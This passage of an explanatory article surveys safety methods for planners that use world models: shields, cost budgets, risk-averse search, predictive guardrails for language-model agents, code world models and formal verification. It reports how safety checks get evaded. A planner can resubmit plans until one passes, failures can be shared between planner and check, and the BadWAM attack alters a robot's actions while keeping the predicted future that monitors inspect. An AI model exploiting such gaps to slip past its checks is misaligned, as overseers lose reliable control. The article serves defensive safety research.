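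Software can find such traps by working backwards. It starts with the set of forbidden states, here any state on square 1. It then adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The shield blocks any action that leads into the finished set, so on square 4 at speed 2 the robot has to brake.

Every state outside the set has at least one action that keeps the robot outside, because otherwise the software would have added that state. A robot that starts outside the set therefore never enters it, whichever of the allowed actions its planner chooses. This holds for any planner, including MuZero or a handwritten controller. If an action can have several outcomes, the software treats it as dangerous when any of them leads into the set, so it needs a list of possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

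The guarantee fails if the list is incomplete. If the programmer forgot that braking can fail on a wet floor, the shield will let the robot roll onto square 3 at speed 2, where a failed brake sends it down the stairs. Once someone notices the omission, the programmer can add "braking may fail" and rerun the calculation.

If the robot learns the transitions from data, tests can estimate how often the model is wrong but can't rule out errors. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that the shield allows is dangerous. If these errors are independent, a robot that takes 1,000 allowed actions has a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one dangerous one. The real risk could be higher, because planners tend to choose actions that their model wrongly rates as good.

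Some filters don't need a full list of transitions. Wang and colleagues describe one that allows an action only if a backup plan, such as braking to a halt, would still work afterwards. Its guarantee holds with high probability if the designers have an approximate model of the machine and a limit on how far disturbances can push it off course.

### A separate budget for harm

Planners with learned models usually have a weaker safeguard than a shield. The designers score harm separately from reward, as a cost, and set a budget for it. The planner then looks for the policy π that solves

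maximise Jᴿ(π) subject to Jᶜ(π) ≤ b

where Jᴿ is the expected total reward, Jᶜ is the expected total cost and b is the budget. If each fall down the stairs costs 1 and the budget is 0, the robot can't justify taking the stairs by the value of the parcel, as it did when the fall was only a penalty in the reward function.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost of this kind to the third version of Dreamer. Its world model learns to predict cost as well as reward. One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action with a variant of the cross-entropy method, in which some of the candidate action sequences come from a policy trained to earn reward. In each round, if enough sequences are predicted to stay within the cost budget, the planner keeps the ones among them with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

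Unlike a shield, this planner still acts when no sequence looks safe, choosing from those that look least harmful.

The planner looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it estimates the cost of the full run by multiplying the average predicted cost per step by the length of the run. If 15 imagined steps have a total cost of 0.03, for example, a run of 1,000 steps has an estimated cost of 2. This avoids errors from the network that predicts long-term cost, but it assumes that danger is spread evenly, so a hazard just beyond the last imagined step has no effect on the estimate. A second version also uses predicted long-term cost to rank the safe sequences. Planning before each action can be too slow, so a third version trains a policy inside the world model and then acts without planning, which leaves no plan to check.

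Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer achieved "nearly zero-cost performance", meaning almost no safety violations, on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to avoid hazards, sometimes using only camera images. It did better than competing methods, both with and without world models. But SafeDreamer learned by trial and error, which would cause real collisions if a robot did it outside a simulator. Its training also relied on the simulator to detect every safety violation, and factories and streets don't provide that information.

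### Avoiding rare disasters

A limit on average cost can allow an occasional catastrophe, and so can maximising average reward. Suppose one route always earns the robot 8 points. Another earns 10 points in 99 runs out of 100, but wrecks the robot in the remaining run, which scores −100. The second route averages 8.9 points, so MuZero with perfect predictions would choose it.

A risk-averse planner can instead compare the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the safe route, this average is 8. For the risky route, the worst tenth consists of the one wreck and nine ordinary runs, which gives (−100 + 9 × 10) / 10 = −1. The planner therefore takes the safe route.

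MuZero's model can't support this calculation because it predicts only the average. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a value-equivalent model can be good enough for planning the best average result but not for planning that takes risk into account. The blended model of the wet corridor, for example, gave the right average but didn't show the risk of slipping.

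*RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, 2026) changes MuZero so that its networks predict a range of possible rewards and values, with their probabilities. During the search, the program samples the reward so far, the rewards along the imagined path, and the value of the situation at its end, then adds them to get possible totals for the whole run. It sorts these totals and gives more weight to the bad ones. Yassin and Wen proved that, under certain assumptions, the method converges to the best risk-averse policy of a restricted kind. It also consistently outperformed other risk-averse methods in tests where it learned from images and on larger combinatorial problems.

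RiskZero still predicts a single next latent state for each action, and it works only with a fixed list of actions. It also doesn't rule out risky actions. If the risky route earned 30 points instead of 10, the average of its worst tenth of outcomes would be 17, and the planner would choose it despite the wrecks. RiskZero also starts with no information about its environment, so if no wreck ever happened in training, its networks would not be trained to predict one.

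### Safe planning from recordings

A system that learns from recordings can avoid having its own accidents in training, though the recordings need to include someone else's. Younger, whose planners had to reach goals without hitting hazards in two simulated tasks, trained a network to estimate the distance from each latent state to the nearest hazard. The planner subtracts a safety margin from this distance, and the result, h, may shrink by at most 5 per cent per step:

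h(next state) ≥ 0.95 × h(present state)

With a margin of 0.2 metres and a hazard 1.2 metres away, h is 1. After one step, h must be at least 0.95, so the robot must still be at least 1.15 metres from the hazard. If the model is right, a robot that follows this rule slows down as it gets closer and never enters the margin.

Two planners that used only sampling, with 128 times as many samples and the same computing time, hit a hazard in 25 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for the planner that improved a sampled plan with gradients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when Younger averaged over all six models trained for this planning horizon.

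The size of the margin mattered much more. On the easier task, widening it from zero to half a metre cut the planner's violation rate from 57 to 7 per cent, but its reward, which peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 metres, fell to 0.6. On the task with more obstacles, violations fell from 37 to 13 per cent with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43 per cent at half a metre. On 26 per cent of steps with the widest margin, the planner could find no nearby plan that satisfied the rule, so it carried out one that broke the rule.

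The learned check was good at recognising danger. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation followed within the planning horizon on about 4 in 10,000 steps where the plan had passed the check and about 3 in 100 where it had failed. Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations came after a plan that had failed. The system had no fallback for when a plan failed, and Younger suggests handing control to a backup controller at that point. Since about 97 in 100 failed checks weren't followed by a violation within the horizon, a backup that stopped the robot would often stop it unnecessarily.

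Tian and colleagues were much less successful at spotting bad plans in advance, since their predicted costs were little better than guessing. The training data may explain the difference. Younger's network learned from recordings that included violations and measured distances to hazards, and the planner checked a new plan at every step. The check therefore depends on sensors measuring the distance to a hazard, which they can do for obstacles but not for many other kinds of harm.

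### Guardrails for language-model agents

Language-model agents use tools to carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. A predictive guardrail uses a language model as a world model to predict what a proposed action would lead to and whether that would break a safety policy. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions are right, whether agents use them, and whether agents behave more safely as a result.

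The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent got no predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and then choose any action. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action, blocked it if the predicted outcome was bad, and requested a revised action, which it also checked. The researchers tested four agents on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. By default, the same language model chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

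Optional predictions raised the safety score on the office tasks for two agents and lowered it for the other two. The gate had a clearer effect:

| Agent | Office safety score, without → with gate | Office task completion score | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
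| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate raised every agent's safety score on the office tasks, but two agents completed noticeably less of their work. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. It also made the agents process about six times as much text per office task and three times as much per household task.

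Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions themselves by having seven models forecast risks in recorded runs. Overall accuracy was misleading because most actions are harmless. If 50 actions in 1,000 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Several models caught far fewer of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next action, even where their overall accuracy held up. Other researchers reported in July 2026 that text-based world models often fail.

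Agents often reacted to predictions without becoming safer. In the office tasks, agents that could ask for predictions did so in 25 to 47 per cent of runs. They changed their action after 88 to 95 per cent of these requests, but by the researchers' measure safety improved in at most 20 per cent of cases. In one run, an agent went ahead without further checks because the learned model predicted no risk.

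The most revealing test replaced the predictions that the gate and the agent received. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks:

| What replaced the prediction | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Nothing (normal prediction) | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The reverse of the prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
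| The result of running the action in an isolated copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed predictions gave the highest safety score, presumably because the agent got so little done that it had few chances to break a rule. Irrelevant text also scored higher on safety than real predictions, so some of a gate's benefit may come from interrupting the agent rather than from the prediction. Showing the agent an action's actual result, obtained by running it in an isolated copy, was no safer than showing it the normal prediction. An accurate check of one action can miss harm from later ones. These results come from one agent, but they show that a higher safety score alone doesn't prove that a predictive guardrail works as intended.

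### When the planner and the check share a mistake

A safety check reduces risk by its full detection rate only if its failures are independent of the planner's. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous plan once in 100 runs and a check misses one dangerous plan in ten. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 1,000 runs. But if both use the same model, the planner may have proposed the dangerous plan because the model predicted that it was safe. The check would then get the same prediction and pass the plan, so dangerous plans could get through almost once in 100 runs.

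Repeated attempts also weaken a check. If a check misses one dangerous plan in ten and the planner can keep submitting different plans, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 dangerous plans will pass. This applies even to an independent check, so designers need to limit the number of attempts or choose a safe default, such as stopping.

Using a second model may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and had Gemini or DeepSeek make the predictions, the gate still raised safety and lowered task completion, and optional predictions still made the agent less safe. Models trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, as members of an ensemble can.

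Wang and colleagues point out that a filter can fail together with the planner if they share a camera, a map or a latent state. They note that safeguards may also share clocks and control over the machine. For the corridor robot, a more independent safeguard would be a downward-facing sensor that cuts power to the wheels when it detects a drop. It doesn't use the camera or the learned model, and the planner can't override it. But it helps only if it detects the edge far enough ahead for the robot to stop.

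A monitor that checks a planner's predictions can also miss problems in the planner's actions. Wang and colleagues describe BadWAM, an attack on robot models that predict the future and choose actions together. The attacker changes the input so that the robot's actions go wrong while its predicted future stays almost the same. In another system, corrupting the predicted future had little effect on the robot's performance, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on the prediction. Checking the predicted future would reveal little about how either system behaves.

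Comparing a model's predictions with what happens provides more recent evidence. Wang and colleagues report that Domberg and Schildbach used mismatches between the two to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. A mismatch could come from a faulty sensor, a change in the environment or an error in the model, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. It also appears only after the system has acted, which may be too late to prevent a fall.

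Even a working shield can make the model less accurate if engineers record its interventions carelessly. Suppose the planner proposes "left" on square 2 and the shield moves the robot right instead. If the log records "left" as the action that took the robot to square 3, the model will learn that going left is safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the action the planner proposed from the one the machine carried out, and a model of the physical world has to learn from the action carried out.

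### Evidence from outside the simulator

The results for SafeDreamer, Younger's planners and the household agents all come from simulators. Wang and colleagues found some tests on physical machines, including tests of a small car that used a safety filter while adapting to disturbances and a robot that used a separate recovery policy to avoid obstacles. These tests show that the methods can work on hardware in particular conditions, but not how often the machines would cause harm over months of use. Other physical robots have learned tasks with a world model, but success at a task doesn't show that a robot explored safely while learning it.

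Small tests can't establish that accidents are rare. If a robot completes 30 runs without one, its true accident rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the number of accidents alongside the total runs, hours or kilometres, and counting how often a safeguard stopped the machine. Without that count, a robot whose safeguard stops every task could look perfectly safe.

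*What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), part of the University of York's work on safety assurance, argues that better predictions alone don't justify confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe. A self-driving car's model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but its engineers also need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor loses accuracy, and at what point their earlier tests no longer apply. Zou argues that most world models don't represent these assumptions and limits explicitly. The argument is conceptual, but it is consistent with Younger's result, in which a useful warning didn't prevent accidents because nobody had specified how the system should respond to it.

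Retraining makes it even harder to show that a system is safe. A new world model can change which plans look safe and can invalidate the margins that engineers chose for the old one, even if the code for the planner and the safety filter stays the same. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning fixed safety tests after each update, releasing the new version gradually and keeping the old one ready to restore. They found little direct evidence about how repeated updates affect safety, because most studies test a single version of a system.

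## Learned models that people can read, correct or verify

Many of the difficulties in predicting and checking MuZero arise because nobody can read its model. If a system instead writes what it has learned as a program, people can read the rules, test them one at a time and change them. Researchers call such a program a code world model.

### A language model writes the rules

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of ten board and card games in the programming language Python. For each game, the system worked as follows:

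1. It played five games with random moves and recorded the positions, legal moves and rewards.
2. The language model read these records and a description of the rules in English, then wrote a program with separate functions for listing the legal moves, computing the next position, recognising the end of the game and giving the score.
3. The system turned the recorded moves into tests. When the program received a recorded position and move, it had to produce the recorded result.
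4. If a test failed, the language model read the error report and wrote a new version. The system kept several versions and usually chose to repair one that already passed many tests or that it had rarely tried to repair.
5. Once every test passed, or the budget ran out, a tree search used the program to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

In the five games without hidden information, the language model wrote accurate programs, and planners using them played about as well as planners with the true rules. The planners using these programs also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its own moves. Two of the five games were new, so the language model couldn't have memorised their code. Overall, the planners beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games.

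For two of the games, the language model also wrote the evaluation function that the search used. Like Deep Blue, the resulting planner has rules and an evaluation function that people can read.

Later work has extended the method and reduced the computing power it needs. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small language models to write such programs. *Mind-Studio* (2026) applies the method to games that players can only partly observe. It allows at most three rounds of repair, each based on up to 20 reported wrong predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes programs as easier to verify than learned networks, but notes that each environment needs its own program.

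These rules are "learned" only in a loose sense, because the language model was given a description of them. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left the description out. For two games that the language model didn't know, none of five attempts passed the tests. For a larger version of tic-tac-toe, two of five did, probably because the model remembered the rules. Aguilar Martín concluded that the language model was translating rules rather than inferring them. MuZero, by contrast, learns without any description, and some other systems also start from experience. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes WorldCoder, which builds a Python model by interacting with its environment and revises the program when it conflicts with what happened.

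### Finding and fixing a wrong rule

Suppose a language model has written this program for the corridor robot:

```python
def next_square(square, action):
    if action == "right":
        return square + 1
    return square - 1
```

The building manager then installs a one-way gate that lets the robot move from square 3 to square 4 but not back. The robot's log now contains a move in which it tried to go left from square 4 and stayed there. The program predicts square 3, so the test fails, and the last line is clearly to blame. A person or a language model can insert two lines above it:

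```python
    if square == 4:
        return 4
```

These lines run only when the robot tries to go left from square 4, so anyone can see that the other predictions haven't changed.

MuZero could make the same mistake. Its dynamics network would receive the latent state for square 4 and the action "left", and return a latent state that the other networks treat like square 3. But it never outputs "square 3", so nobody can compare its prediction with the log in the same way. The error might show up only as a slightly wrong value. An engineer who noticed it would have no single line to edit, because the network uses the same weights for every action on every square. The engineer would have to retrain the network on more experience at the gate.

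A repaired program can be wrong too. The language model might have written a rule that going left does nothing on even-numbered squares. That rule would pass every test if the log contained no attempt to go left from square 2. A person reading the program would probably question the rule, because even numbers have no apparent connection to a gate.

### Passing every test and still losing

Aguilar Martín showed how much damage an untested rule can do in a small chess-like game on a 25-square board. An added rule gave the win to the player with more pieces if the game reached 100 turns. This rule decided only 2.5 per cent of games between random players, but about half of those between competent planners.

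If the tests come from N random games and the rule affects a share r of such games, the probability that the tests miss it is

(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253, a program without the rule has a 36 per cent chance of passing a test of 40 games, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing one of 200 games.

Aguilar Martín asked a language model to write the program 20 times from a description that omitted the rule. Nine programs passed all their tests, and the rule had not decided any of the games in those tests. Planners using these programs scored 34.5 per cent against a planner with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. Equal players would score about 50 per cent.

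A handwritten program that lacked only this rule scored 40 per cent, so the language model's programs may have had other faults. Yet the handwritten program was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions its planner considered. This problem is familiar from learned networks, where average accuracy is also a poor guide to the few predictions that decide the result.

Showing the language model more games didn't reliably teach it the missing rule, even when the examples came from the relevant positions. Adding the rule to the description worked much better. All 20 programs then passed, and their planners scored 47 per cent. But somebody had to know that the rule was missing before they could add it.

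In a tiny game, a tester can check every position and move. Aguilar Martín did this for a tic-tac-toe program, comparing it with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and for all 16,167 moves, and found no error that could affect a planner. Larger games have too many positions for this, so the tests need to include the positions that a competent planner will reach. In an artificial game called Beacon, a deliberately faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games, but a planner using it lost every real game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault.

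### Hidden cards and moving arms

In a card game, a planner also has to guess what it can't see. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second program that proposes hidden events, such as which cards the opponent drew. The system tests a proposal by running the game's rules on it and checking whether the result matches what the player saw. Passing this test shows that the proposed events are possible, but not how likely they are.

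At first, the records used to write the programs included every player's hidden information. Even then, the method failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still got at least a fifth of the test moves wrong. When the records contained only what one player could see, the second program's accuracy in a bargaining game fell from 100 to 67 per cent. The planner's results worsened less, and it still beat or matched Gemini, though Gemini was a weak opponent in gin rummy and often forfeited.

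Tests of moves can also miss mistakes about what each player can see. Aguilar Martín described a masked version of tic-tac-toe but left out the rule about hidden marks. The resulting program predicted every tested move correctly, but only 2 per cent of its predictions about what a player could see were right.

Physical systems cause a different problem. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested programs that three language models wrote for a simulated arm with two joints. The programs often predicted the next moment well, but they all treated the fingertip as a point moving freely through space instead of computing its position from the joint angles, which made planning worse.

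For example, suppose a simpler arm, one metre long, points right and turns upwards by one degree per step. A program that predicts the fingertip will move in a straight line is wrong by about 0.15 millimetres after one step. After 90 steps, the real fingertip is one metre above the joint, but the program puts it 1.57 metres up and one metre to the right, where the arm can't reach. The program could easily pass a test of single steps, but a person who knows how arms work could see that the code leaves out the angles.

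Noise makes the tests less useful. In chess, a predicted position either matches the record or doesn't, but two readings from a real sensor can differ even when nothing has moved. Designers therefore have to decide how large an error to tolerate, and the errors from a wrong law of motion may fall within that tolerance. Lehrach and colleagues handle dice and shuffled cards by treating chance as another player with a known list of moves, but nobody can write such a list for everything that might disturb a robot.

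Designers can use code only where they know the mechanism. *CodeWAM* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, uses a program to compute how the car itself will move under each candidate plan, and a learned model to predict from camera images how the surrounding scene will change. People can check the car's motion against a written vehicle model, but the learned model still predicts the behaviour of other road users, which is much harder to describe.

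### Correcting a model in words

People who can't write code might still be able to correct a model by describing what it gets wrong. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024) proposes models that use a written description of an environment to predict how it will behave. For example, if someone tells the corridor robot that the floor at square 4 is wet, its model should predict that the robot may slip there. Earlier methods mostly used language to improve a policy directly. Correcting the model instead could improve plans for many goals at once, since the wet floor affects the robot whether it is going to the dock or delivering a parcel.

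This works only if the model interprets new descriptions correctly. It may have learned about ramps and wet floors but not about wet ramps. The paper therefore emphasises generalisation to new combinations, using a game called MESSENGER. Editing a program also leaves a rule that people can read, but giving the model a sentence does not, so people have to test whether its predictions changed as they intended.

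Recent work on language and world models doesn't always pursue this kind of correction. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that receives an instruction and an image of its surroundings. One network proposes paths, another shortlists them, a world model generates video of the results, and a final network helps choose between them. The instruction specifies the task but doesn't correct the world model's predictions. In a way, Aguilar Martín's experiment came closer to the 2024 idea, because adding a sentence about the missing rule produced a better model that people could also read.

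### Proofs about a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may never find its worst failures. They propose combining three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
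- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The shield for the rolling corridor robot was a small example. Its world model was a list of transitions, its specification was "never enter square 1", and its verifier was the calculation that worked backwards from the staircase. People don't need to understand how the planner itself works.

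Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide, from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, and at level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A trained black box is at level 1, so MuZero's network could reach level 1 at most. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main challenge to be making such programs accurate enough.

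A guarantee can be weaker than a yes-or-no proof. It can limit the probability of harm, or give an estimate that would become correct with enough computing. It can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the system provably meets the specification for n steps according to the model, then it will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

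(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001, this is 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is difficult for a learned model in unfamiliar situations.

### Is the proof only as good as the model?

The main objection to this approach is that proving something about a model doesn't prove it about the world. Andrew Dickson, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, writes that such guarantees "will at best pertain only to severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

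In the post, a co-author of the original proposal accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model can be conservative instead of exact. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

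A more cautious model can, however, limit what the robot is able to do. Suppose a person is walking in the robot's corridor. If the model allows the person to step in front of the robot at any moment, it may be possible to prove the robot safe only when it stands still. If the model assumes that people keep their distance, the robot can move, but the assumption may be false. It is difficult to find a set of behaviours that includes what people really do and still lets the robot do something useful.

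The post also proposes monitoring the system and switching to a backup controller when observations don't match the model. The verifier could check only that the backup could still recover, as some safety filters do, but proving this would also require a model.

Another reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine them. This is a good reason to prefer explicit assumptions, but it doesn't show that anyone can write accurate ones for a city or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only in the system's weights, and people would then have to translate it, as in the example of the diamond in the vault.

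In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He doubts that researchers can build models that are both cautious and useful, or specify nontrivial safety properties. He likes the idea of monitoring, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. His request for a demonstration is harder to answer than this criticism of monitoring, which seems too strong because a monitor can check whether the assumptions behind a conditional guarantee still hold.

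### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to provide the largest test of the idea. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs mathematically. Dalrymple was its first director.

ARIA has since stopped selecting a dedicated team to train specialised systems for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying for such a team. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical models and proofs. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers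 has become less likely.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses its applications first on cybersecurity. The programme's page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, but let first-round projects finish. Some theoretical work on world models continues. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

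Software is easier to prove things about than a street or a power grid, because the code describes exactly what the program is supposed to do. The hardware can still fail. Ammann points to an earlier US programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make proofs much easier to produce. It would be weaker evidence that people can build trustworthy models of the physical world, which was the harder part of the original plan. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices.

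### Verifying a neural model

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a learned network directly, without replacing it with readable code. Reachability analysis, for example, starts with a range of possible situations and computes a region guaranteed to contain every situation the network could predict next. If that region contains no forbidden situations, the network predicts no violation from any of the starting situations.

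The computed region is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a model rotates a square by 45 degrees per step, and the verifier encloses each result in an upright square. The enclosing square becomes about 1.4 times as wide with each step. After ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the original, although the true shape hasn't grown. The verifier may then be unable to rule out a collision that the model never predicts.

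*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) tracks the possible states over time using shapes more flexible than boxes, and works with both handwritten and neural dynamics. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that the verification tool NNV, which first covered ordinary and convolutional networks, now also handles recurrent networks and networks that describe continuous change.

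The difficulty of verifying a neural world model depends on the number of weights, the number of steps, the range of starting situations and the property to prove, so there is no single size below which engineers can verify one. They may be able to verify a large network for one step from a narrow range of inputs, but not a much smaller one over a long plan. Nobody seems to have verified a model as large as MuZero's over the length of its searches. Ammann warns in a 2026 plan that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable.

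Ammann's plan favours *certificates*, which are hard to find but easier to check. A certificate might assign a number to every state so that no transition increases the number and every forbidden state has a higher number than any starting state. The system then can't reach a forbidden state. The verifier checks only single transitions, so its errors don't build up over a long plan, and an untrusted AI system can search for the certificate.

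Even a perfect verifier would leave two problems with MuZero. Engineers couldn't easily state "never enter square 1" in terms of its unlabelled latent state, and even if they proved that the model never predicts a fall, the robot could still fall wherever the model is wrong. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) therefore argues that agents should build a symbolic description alongside their predictive model as they learn, and measure how far the two differ. The symbolic description could let engineers state the property, but they would still have to check how well the model matches the world.
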